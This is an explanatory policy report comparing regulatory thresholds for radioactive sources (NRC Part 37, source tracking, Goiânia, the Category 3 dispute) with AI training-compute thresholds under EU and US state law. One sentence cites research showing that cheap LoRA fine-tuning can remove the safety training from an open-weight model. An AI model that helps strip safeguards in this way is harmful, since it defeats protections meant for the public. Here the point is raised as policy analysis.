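The investigation covers the past seven years, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. It includes an FBI criminal history check and verification of the applicant's identity, jobs and education. The licensee must also speak to references, including, if possible, some the applicant didn't suggest. The licensee may not refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or a dismissed charge, and the applicant can correct mistakes in the record before a final refusal. People without approval need an escort. Every ten years the licensee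 repeats the fingerprinting and the FBI check, but not the rest of the investigation.

#### Detection, response and the police

Licensees must keep the material in a security zone and be able to detect any unauthorized entry without delay. They also need a written security plan, yearly refresher training for staff, and regular tests of alarms and other equipment. If someone steals or sabotages the material, or tries to, the licensee must ask the police for an armed response immediately and tell the NRC within four hours.

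Part 37 does not require licensees to employ armed guards, so it relies heavily on local police. At least once a year, the licensee must contact the police to describe the site, the material and the security measures, and to explain that it will call for armed help in an attack. The NRC cannot order a police department to cooperate. If the police decline, or don't answer within 60 days, the licensee has three business days to tell the NRC.

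#### Transfers and shipments

Before transferring a Category 1 or 2 quantity, the sender must check with an NRC database or the regulator that issued the recipient's license that the license allows the type, form and quantity of material. In an emergency, when neither is available, the sender may accept a written statement from the recipient, but must confirm it by the end of the next business day.

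For a Category 1 shipment, the sender also asks each state on the route whether it plans to provide a police escort. The NRC and the states' governors must normally receive notice at least four days before departure, and everyone who gets the schedule must keep it confidential.

### The National Source Tracking System

A license usually states the maximum amount its holder may possess but doesn't list each source, so for years the NRC knew who was allowed to have large sources but not exactly which ones they had. Congress required a tracking system in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and about 1,300 licensees began reporting to it in January 2009.

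The system covers sealed sources that individually reach Category 2, including sources of four materials that Part 37 does not list, such as polonium-210. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires a licensee that makes, transfers, receives, disassembles or disposes of such a source to report the transaction by the end of the next business day. Both the sender and the recipient report a transfer, so the NRC can notice if a source leaves one licensee and never reaches the other. Every January, licensees compare their actual inventories with the database and correct any differences.

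The NRC and the states are responsible for about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities. The NRC previously counted 76,000 tracked sources. About 52 percent were in Category 1, and most were cobalt-60. Category 1's share is large partly because a sterilization plant can contain hundreds of strong cobalt sources, each counted separately.

The system records transactions but does not track sources in real time, according to an archived NRC page. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* states that a company need not report moving a source between two sites on the same license or taking it to most temporary jobsites. A radiography camera can therefore travel to a different pipeline every week while its entry stays the same. The FAQ also states that manufacturers don't report bulk material they store for making future sources.

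Part 37 also differs from the tracking system in that it applies to the combined activity of sources kept together. The six gauges in the storeroom trigger Part 37 as a group, but none is large enough on its own for the tracking database. A source that decays below Category 2 automatically loses its "active" status in the database, although the NRC keeps its record.

The NRC uses the tracking data to decide who should receive security warnings and to set inspection priorities. If someone finds a tracked source in the wrong place, the NRC can look up its last owner. The public has no access to the data because a list of large sources and their addresses would help a thief.

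Canada uses the same cutoff. At the end of 2025, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) had 202,838 sealed sources in its national register, but it required reports of every movement only for the 95,239 in Categories 1 and 2.

### The IAEA Code of Conduct

The international counterpart to these rules is the Code of Conduct, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in its present form in September 2003. It covers Categories 1 to 3 but recommends a national register only for Categories 1 and 2. It also recommends that states check the trustworthiness of people who work with sources, plan for the recovery of lost sources, and base security requirements on their own threat assessments.

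The Code has never been legally binding. When the Board first discussed the idea in 1999, members' statements suggested that a code would be the most widely acceptable option, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003). Participants in a 2001 workshop of African countries in Addis Ababa wanted the Code to be binding. The drafters strengthened its security provisions after September 11 but kept it voluntary.

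States express support for the voluntary Code by writing to the IAEA's Director General. The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* web page reports that 153 states have done so and links to a list from August 2025. The letter only has to say that the state endorses the IAEA's efforts and "is working towards following" the Code. A state can send one before it has a working register, so the number of letters is a poor measure of how well countries control their sources.

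The Code matters most in trade, because a country with strict rules can still export a source to one without them. Before allowing the export of a Category 1 or 2 source, a state should satisfy itself that the recipient is authorized and that the importing state can oversee the source. It should also notify the importing state before shipment and, for Category 1, first obtain that state's consent. Separate IAEA guidance, revised in 2011, sets out the procedure, and states nominate contact points to handle the requests.

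### The 2026 proposal to relax Part 37

In April 2026 the NRC proposed to remove or loosen several Part 37 requirements as part of the rewrite under Executive Order 14300. It estimated that the changes would save $111.7 million over ten years, or about $116,000 per licensee.

| Duty | Current rule | Proposed rule | Savings over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher training | Every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
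| Checking that Category 2 material is present | Every week | No set check | $32.1 million |
| Repeating criminal history checks | Every ten years | No repeat | $5.4 million |
| Testing alarms and other equipment | As the manufacturer suggests, or yearly | No separate requirement | $1.7 million |
| Coordinating with the police | Every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |
| Disabling parked vehicles that carry sources | Removing the key is not enough | Removing the key is enough | $0.5 million |

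Licensees would still have to retrain staff after a significant change to their security program, and contact the police after a change that made the material more vulnerable. They would no longer send the NRC their certifications of reviewing officials, which number only about 11 a year nationwide.

The NRC argues that the remaining rules would keep the material secure because licensees must still detect and respond to any unauthorized access. The change on vehicle keys makes practical sense because most modern cars won't start without their own electronic key, but the case for some of the other changes is weaker.

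The NRC says weekly checks add little because workers handle many Category 2 sources, such as radiography cameras, almost every day. But the current rule already accepts ordinary use as a check, so it adds little work for a busy radiography company. The NRC assumes that every licensee spends an hour of a manager's time on the check each week, which probably overstates the savings. The check matters most for sources that nobody is using. Its original purpose was to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, and alarms that detect unauthorized entry help less against someone who is allowed to be there.

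The ten-year reinvestigations also address insiders. According to the NRC, none has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. This is evidence that they find little, but thirteen years is barely more than one cycle, and knowing that another check is coming may discourage misconduct. The NRC points out that a reviewing official can withdraw access at any time if new information emerges, but without reinvestigations the official is less likely to hear about a conviction in another state.

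Cutting back on police coordination would save very little. The NRC assumes it takes two hours a year and costs each licensee about $176. After three years, a police department could easily have replaced the officers who knew the site.

The NRC asked the public specific questions about the reinvestigations, the police visits and the certifications, but not about training or weekly checks, which account for 92 percent of the savings. Its estimate gives no figure for any added risk of theft, so it cannot show whether the savings justify that risk.

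The comment period closed on May 11, 2026. As of September 1, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Licensees have to follow the current rule until a final rule takes effect. Agreement States regulate about 780 of the 960 licensees, and if those states again need time to adopt the changes, most licensees will have to wait longer.

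## How amount-based tiers have failed, and what was changed

Putting a source in the right tier doesn't protect people if its owner later abandons it. In 1987, an abandoned cancer therapy source killed four people in Goiânia, Brazil. Critics also object to where the thresholds are set and what they measure, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower them.

### The Goiânia accident

In June 1971 Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) approved a private clinic's import of a cesium-137 source for a therapy machine. The clinic's license made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible and required them to report any significant change. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the clinic moved out around the end of 1985, leaving the machine behind while its ownership was in dispute, and nobody told CNEN. Most of the building was demolished,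 and the treatment rooms were left derelict.

On September 13, 1987, two people took the source from the clinic to sell as scrap, and its capsule later broke. The capsule held cesium chloride, a salt that dissolves easily and spreads as a powder. The salt glowed blue in the dark, so friends and relatives came to look, and several families ended up with fragments. A number of people were ill before one of them suspected the source and brought the remains to the city's health department. The IAEA's *Radiation sources* reports that a physicist detected the radiation on September 29, sixteen days after the source was taken.

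Four people died within four weeks of entering the hospital. Their estimated doses ranged from 4.5 to over 6 Gy, though two patients with similar doses survived. Radiation burned 28 people. Health workers screened about 112,000 people, more than a tenth of the city, and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. The dose rate one meter from the worst spots was as high as 2 Sv an hour, enough to cause radiation sickness in about half an hour.

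The clean-up of about 90 grams of salt lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic meters of waste. The authorities found significant contamination in 85 houses, evacuated 200 people from 41 of them, and demolished seven. They also stripped the topsoil from large areas.

The IAEA categories did not exist yet, but it is easy to work out where the source would have fallen. It contained 50.9 TBq at the time of the accident, and the D value for cesium-137 is 0.1 TBq:

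A/D = 50.9 / 0.1 = 509

The Goiânia source falls in Category 2 by its ratio, which was only 740 even when the source was new, at 74 TBq. The IAEA nevertheless puts cancer therapy machines in Category 1, and the accident is a good reason to do so.

A higher category would probably not have prevented the accident, though, because the stricter duties would still have needed a licensee who was there to carry them out. Under today's US rules, the holder of a Category 1 source must detect any removal immediately, while the holder of a Category 2 source must check on it weekly.

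Brazil's oversight was weak after licensing. CNEN inspected new facilities before it licensed them, but the Ministry of Health was responsible for later inspections of medical sites. The Ministry had delegated these to the states, some of which did more than others. CNEN therefore relied on the clinic to report its own lapse. An annual inventory report, like the one the NRC now requires for tracked sources, offers some protection because the regulator can treat a missing report as a warning.

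#### What changed afterwards

Accidents like the one in Goiânia had happened before, including one in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983 that the IAEA called "strikingly similar." But countries had published little about some of these accidents, so other countries could not learn from them. After Goiânia, the agency said it intended to review every serious radiological accident and publish a detailed account. It also began helping countries collect and store radioactive sources no longer in use.

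Another recommendation was for a warning sign that ordinary people would understand. In its 2000 review of accidents, the IAEA found that some had happened even though the device carried the standard three-bladed radiation symbol, which most people don't recognize as a warning. In 2007 the IAEA and the International Organization for Standardization introduced an additional sign for Categories 1 to 3. It shows a skull and a running figure on a red background.

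The IAEA also advised regulators to consider a source's physical and chemical form when they license its manufacture. The D value for cesium-137 is the same whether the cesium is a soluble powder or a solid that doesn't crumble or dissolve, but the Goiânia disaster would have been much smaller with such a solid. The US National Research Council did not recommend that the government promote replacements for cesium chloride sources until 2008, according to *Goiania's Legacy*, an article from the International Radiation Protection Association.

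### Lost and stolen sources today

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of material that has escaped regulatory control. It received 4,626 reports from 1993 to the end of 2025, including 730 of thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55 percent of the thefts happened during authorized transport, rising to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the material had not been recovered in more than 59 percent of the transport cases. That is about 240 of roughly 400 thefts.

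About 68 percent of these incidents probably had no connection with trafficking or malicious use, nearly 8 percent probably did, and the motive in the rest is unclear, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). For 2024, the IAEA (2025) classed only three of 147 incidents as probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Thieves often seem to want the device or its scrap value, as in Goiânia.

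The stolen sources are also mostly weak. A summary of the 2024 cases by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists 20 thefts. Of these, 18 involved Category 4 or 5 sources, ten of which were still missing. The other two involved Category 2 or 3 sources, which the authorities recovered. Another Category 2 source was missing in a case where the motive was unclear. There are far more weak sources to steal, so we can't conclude from these figures that the heavier security on strong sources works.

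The database is unreliable for tracking trends. Reports rose to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year. The other 111 may have had no incidents, or may have had some that they did not notice or report.

### The dispute over Category 3

Part 37 and the US tracking system both start at Category 2. A source with an A/D ratio of 9.9 is practically as dangerous as one with a ratio of 10.1, but the NRC does not track it, and the seller need not check the buyer's license with the regulator that issued it. Any threshold creates an abrupt change in requirements, and the argument is over how large this one should be.

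The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested these controls more than once and found that unauthorized people could get Category 3 material.

#### What GAO asked for

In 2016 GAO recommended that the NRC add Category 3 sources to the National Source Tracking System and Category 3 licenses to its national licensing database. It also wanted sellers to confirm a buyer's license with the regulator before every Category 3 transfer. GAO noted that the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, because it was already evaluating these ideas.

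Three years later GAO recommended extra security measures for high-risk Category 3 quantities. It also recommended these measures where certain Category 3 sources at a single facility add up to Category 2. Part 37, by contrast, adds sources together only if they are behind a common barrier. In July 2022, GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* called on the NRC to require the license check immediately and add security features to its licensing process.

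#### The rule that failed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose to write a rule instead of acting immediately. Its executive director asked the commissioners to approve a draft in *Proposed Rule* (Dorman, 2022). According to the NRC's later summary, the draft would have required sellers of Category 3 quantities to verify the buyer's license through the NRC's verification system or with the regulator that issued it. Companies could have transferred a generally licensed device containing a Category 3 quantity only to someone with a specific license. The draft would also have strengthened checks on new applicants. The summary lists no requirement to track Category 3 sources, so the draft was already more modest than what GAO had asked for in 2016.

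The vote came in March 2024. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Chair Hanson and Commissioners Wright, Caputo and Crowell. In *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Wright accepted two minor updates to how a seller can confirm a license but, citing the staff's own regulatory analysis, opposed the new Category 3 requirements and the stronger checks on applicants. Caputo, in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, also approved part of the draft and disapproved part. The commission announced that it was "unable to reach a decision," so the draft failed. On April 2 the NRC dropped the rulemaking, though it planned to pursue the two minor updates separately.

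In June 2024 the NRC confirmed that nearly all work on GAO's recommendations had stopped, according to GAO's 2024 report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, which has the same main title as the 2022 report. GAO then suggested that Congress order the NRC to put Category 3 licenses in the licensing database and Category 3 sources in the tracking system. The Securing our Radioactive Materials Act, introduced in February 2025, includes part of what GAO proposed. GAO reported that the bill was still in committee a year later.

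#### Where it stands in 2026

There is no sign that the NRC will take up the rule again. The NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists more than a dozen planned rules, and none would tighten controls on Category 3.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed standard general licenses that would let a company obtain fixed gauges, which are typically Category 3, by registering. The abandoned draft, by contrast, would have steered Category 3 devices toward users with specific licenses. The new registration would at least give the NRC a record of each holder before delivery, which the existing general license does not.

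GAO's case is much stronger for the license check than for tracking. Sellers of Category 1 and 2 quantities already make the same check, and the database for it exists. Tracking would burden licensees more, because they would have to report on many more sources. A commissioner could sensibly accept the check and reject tracking. The journalist Timothy Gardner reported the NRC's general answer, which is that its current requirements keep material in every category safe and secure. That is hard to accept as a complete answer, because GAO's tests have shown otherwise.

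Moving the check down to Category 3 would create a new step at the D value, but that would be a better place for a step because a source below the D value is unlikely to cause severe injury.

### Does the D value measure the wrong harm?

GAO also objects to using the D value as a basis for security rules. For its 2019 report, GAO assumed that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation, according to the NRC's page on that audit. Evacuations can kill people without any radiation, mainly those who are old or seriously ill. The D value doesn't include these deaths or the financial losses, and a source too weak to cause severe injury can still make a building unusable.

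In 2019 an accident involving a small quantity of radioactive material at a hospital led to $150 million in clean-up and other costs for one building, Homeland Security Today reported from GAO's work. That is more than the $111.7 million the NRC expects its proposed relaxation to save all Part 37 licensees in the country over ten years.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have made a similar criticism. Their 2008 report that recommended replacing cesium chloride also urged the NRC to consider how much land a source could contaminate and make unusable. In 2021 another of their committees recommended considering cancer risk and economic and social effects when categorizing sources.

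#### The case for keeping it

An NRC spokesperson told Gardner that the agency still treats early deaths and deterministic injuries as the main consequences to guard against. The IAEA left out economic damage because it considered it too hard to compare between countries.

The Goiânia accident supports the IAEA's position. The agency attributed the huge volume of waste directly to the strict clean-up levels that the Brazilian authorities chose under political and public pressure. Their limits for the initial response were about a tenth of the lowest levels at which international guidance recommended intervening. With looser limits, the same 50.9 TBq would have produced less waste and cost less to clean up. GAO's figure of 1,500 deaths also depends on how many people the authorities decide to move. An accident's consequences therefore depend partly on the source and partly on what a government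 does afterwards, and a regulator knows only the source when assigning a category.

A cost-based threshold would also have to be low. If a small amount can close a building, many laboratories and hospitals would need some of the security that now starts at Category 2.

These are good reasons not to replace the D value with a dollar figure, but weaker reasons for ignoring contamination altogether. The D values are themselves uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so imprecision alone can't rule out a measure of contamination. The NRC already considers contamination in its registration levels for gauges and its clean-up funding rules. A second threshold for material that spreads easily, used alongside the D value, would address much of the criticism without requiring anyone to predict how a government will react. It would also give manufacturers a reason to stop using cesium chloride.

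### Are the lower tiers over-regulated?

GAO wants more control below Category 2, but the NRC's current program is based on the view that there is too much control in general. The NRC describes every rule on its 2026 list as deregulatory except the annual fee schedule. In the same document, it says its focus is "activities that add power to the grid," which have little to do with gauges or hospital sources. The rules for these are on the list because Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to revise all its rules.

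There is a reasonable case for lighter rules in the lower tiers. Most licensees have sources that could not seriously injure many people, and even a small unnecessary requirement adds up across thousands of licensees. The burden is heaviest for small firms, which spread the cost of an application or a safety officer over fewer sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents its May 2026 proposals on general licenses and industrial radiography partly as removing "anti-competitive barriers." Over-regulation can also cause harm that accident databases would not record. The best example is the clean-up funding rule for germanium-68, which kept useful scans from patients.

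The NRC also has some evidence that particular duties achieve little, such as the ten-year reinvestigations that have never led to anyone losing access.

The NRC's own savings estimates, though, count against the claim about lower tiers in particular. The package that includes the new general licenses would save about $130 per licensee, compared with about $116,000 for the changes to Part 37, which covers only Categories 1 and 2. Most of the savings are therefore in the tiers where an accident or theft would be worst.

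Much of the NRC's case for relaxing Part 37 is that some duties duplicate others. In *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the agency proposes to drop the requirement for a backup means of communication and the separate program for testing alarms. The NRC reasons that licensees must already be able to detect and respond to a theft, so their equipment has to work anyway, and that daily use would reveal most faults.

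This is fine for a door sensor that staff trigger every morning, but less convincing for a backup radio link that nobody uses until the main one fails. The value of a requirement to achieve a result depends on how well someone can check it before an emergency, and a test is the obvious way to check.

It is possible to work out roughly how much extra risk would cancel the savings. Spread over ten years, $111.7 million is about $11.2 million a year. Taking GAO's upper figure for the damage from a dirty bomb,

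$11.2 million / $30 billion ≈ 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700

If the changes raised the annual chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 2,700, they would cost more than they save, even without counting deaths. If the damage were $3 billion, the break-even increase would be about 1 in 270. The NRC gives no estimate of the added risk.

The agency now has more time to produce one. In February 2026, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed October 27, 2026, as the publication date for the final Part 37 rule. That date has since slipped to March 2027.

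### How often serious accidents happen

Serious accidents with radioactive sources are rare. The IAEA's article on Goiânia includes a count of serious radiation accidents reported worldwide from 1945 to 1987, excluding accidents to patients and exposures outside the Chernobyl site.

| Type of facility | Accidents | People overexposed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities | 27 | 272 | 35 |
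| Industry | 42 | 84 | 20 |
| Research | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Medicine | 4 | 62 | 4 |

Outside nuclear facilities, there were 53 reported accidents and 24 deaths in 43 years, or a little over one accident a year. The true number of accidents is higher, because some, such as hand injuries among industrial radiographers, were never reported to the IAEA. Lost or stolen sources in Mexico, Algeria, Morocco and Brazil caused most of the deaths among the public.

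These figures are hard to turn into a rate because there is no reliable worldwide count of sources in use. The United States has about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities, and Canada has about 95,000 sources in those categories. Even ten serious accidents a year across the two countries, an alarming number, would be fewer than six for every 100,000 strong sources.

Theft rates are easier to calculate for transport, because the IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material each year. About 400 reported thefts over 33 years is 12 a year, or roughly one for every 1.6 million shipments. The real rate could be several times higher because of underreporting, but it would still be low.

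Lesser problems are much more common. The NRC reported over 2,000 events involving nuclear materials from 2010 through 2019, according to Homeland Security Today. Based on the roughly 22,700 specific licensees in the country today, that is about one event a year for every 110 licensees.

The reformers can cite these low rates as a sign that the rules are stricter than the danger requires, and GAO's supporters can cite them as a sign that the rules are working. Accident counts can't settle which reading is right because nearly all of them come from countries that already had controls of some kind.

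They are even less help with deliberate attacks. As far as is publicly known, nobody has set off a dirty bomb. Thirty years without an attack would be almost certain if the chance of one were 1 in 2,700 a year, but would still happen about one time in five if the chance were 5 percent a year. The absence of attacks therefore can't show whether the Part 37 savings are worth having, and the decision has to rest on judgments about how well alarms, background checks and local police would work against an attacker.

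## Setting and applying a training-compute threshold for AI

Regulators of radioactive sources can learn from decades of accidents, but lawmakers have no comparable record for advanced AI models. They want to know which models need attention before the public starts using them. Most have begun with training compute, which developers can estimate in advance. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶.

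### How to count the operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers divide the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program adjusts the parameters as the model works through them. For a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, the number of operations is about

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six.

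Take two models from Meta. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is 63 percent of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The larger model is nearly four times over the EU threshold but well under the American one.

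The formula can overstate training compute for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, about six times the EU threshold, while counting only those used for each token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold.

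Developers can also work from their hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the Commission uses a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes a share of 50 percent. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks.

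The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the IAEA's D values, which is a factor of ten or more, but it still matters near the threshold. A developer who honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have a true total just above 10²⁵.

Checking a developer's compute figure from outside is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the true total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ is below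 it.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Applying this rule takes some judgment, because training now involves much more than one pass through a text dataset.

Synthetic data is text that another model has written. If the data isn't public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including any text it threw away. Suppose Meta had used a private 405-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion as part of the smaller model's 15 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add

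2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8.1 × 10²⁴

The smaller model's total would rise to 1.44 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. If the same synthetic text were publicly available, the total would drop back to 6.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. This exclusion is practical, but it means two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold.

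In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's training doesn't count toward the smaller one's total, so a model can gain a lot from a 10²⁶ model and still stay under 10²⁵. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering distilled versions of frontier models whose own compute cost more than $5 million.

Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts tasks such as math problems, and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Under the Commission's general rule, compute spent on failed attempts should count, as it does for discarded synthetic text. Compute spent training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count. The 6 × P × D formula is of little use because the amount of text generated per adjustment varies widely, so developers will mostly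 need hardware records.

Compute used for safety tests doesn't count toward the threshold, nor does compute used for experiments that only add to the staff's knowledge. Excluding safety tests is sensible, because counting them would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less.

The count for the Commission's lower threshold, 10²³, includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so a developer may need two totals for the same model.

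### When another company modifies a model

Under the guidelines, a company that downloads an open-weight model such as Llama and trains it further takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, equivalent to training on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications this large as exceptional.

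If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that couldn't estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would therefore reach the limit with about a quarter of the compute allowed to a company that could.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. An absolute limit would have favored companies that modify small models. But the Commission gives no calculation to show why the fraction should be a third rather than, say, a tenth.

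The rule works best for modifications that add broad new abilities and poorly for those that remove safeguards, which can be very cheap. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), by Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, describes removing safeguards for less than $200. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee such small modifications and plan for them, which is difficult once the model is on other people's computers.

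### The thresholds in law

The table below lists the main compute thresholds. The details on New York come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models over 10²³ that generate language, or images or video from text (an indicator only) | Applies since August 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
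| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models over 10²⁵ (a presumption) | Applies since August 2025 | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Models over 10²⁶, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections |
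| New York RAISE Act | Models over 10²⁶ from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |

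Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

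The revenue test in California and New York exempts universities and small companies from the heaviest duties. It also exempts a start-up with billions in investment but few sales, whose model could be as dangerous as a large company's. California partly closes this gap by requiring smaller developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious incidents and publish basic information about their models.

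California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward a model's total, but a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own compute exceeds 10²⁶.

#### How lawmakers chose the numbers

The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when it separated the most advanced models from the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best known of those models, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

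The Biden administration's executive order had set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations two months earlier. No publicly known model had reached that figure, so the order was aimed at the next generation. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at full speed. California's legislators kept the 10²⁶ figure after President Trump revoked the order, and New York's used it too.

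The Commission's 10²³ indicator has the most detailed derivation. A recital in the AI Act describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. To turn this into a compute threshold, the Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The model with the most parameters used the least compute because it was trained on comparatively little data.

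Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after dropping several academic and nonprofit research models from its examples, on the grounds that the Act shouldn't cover models of that kind. The threshold therefore depends partly on a choice about whom to regulate.

#### Presumptions and exceptions

Neither EU compute threshold determines a model's status by itself. A model that only transcribes speech isn't a general-purpose model, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because it can do only one kind of task.

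A developer has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers how capable the model is without them.

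Legally, a model has such "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, so a developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ today but is far behind the leading models can reasonably argue for an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The case for compute as a first filter

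Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They start from the premise that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Researchers had found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text.

Heim and Koessler's other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, when no one can yet test the model. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts people who can't afford to train a large model. Its use is also relatively hard to hide, because cloud companies and chip suppliers have their own records.

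They proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer study, and didn't think it could measure risk precisely. They argued that regulators shouldn't use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. Tests of what the model can do are better suited to that.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case for 10²⁶, pointing out that only a few companies could train models with that much compute, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while any threshold is abrupt. It considers a threshold useful if it is a workable compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure.

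### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds fixed in law would probably fail to reduce risk.

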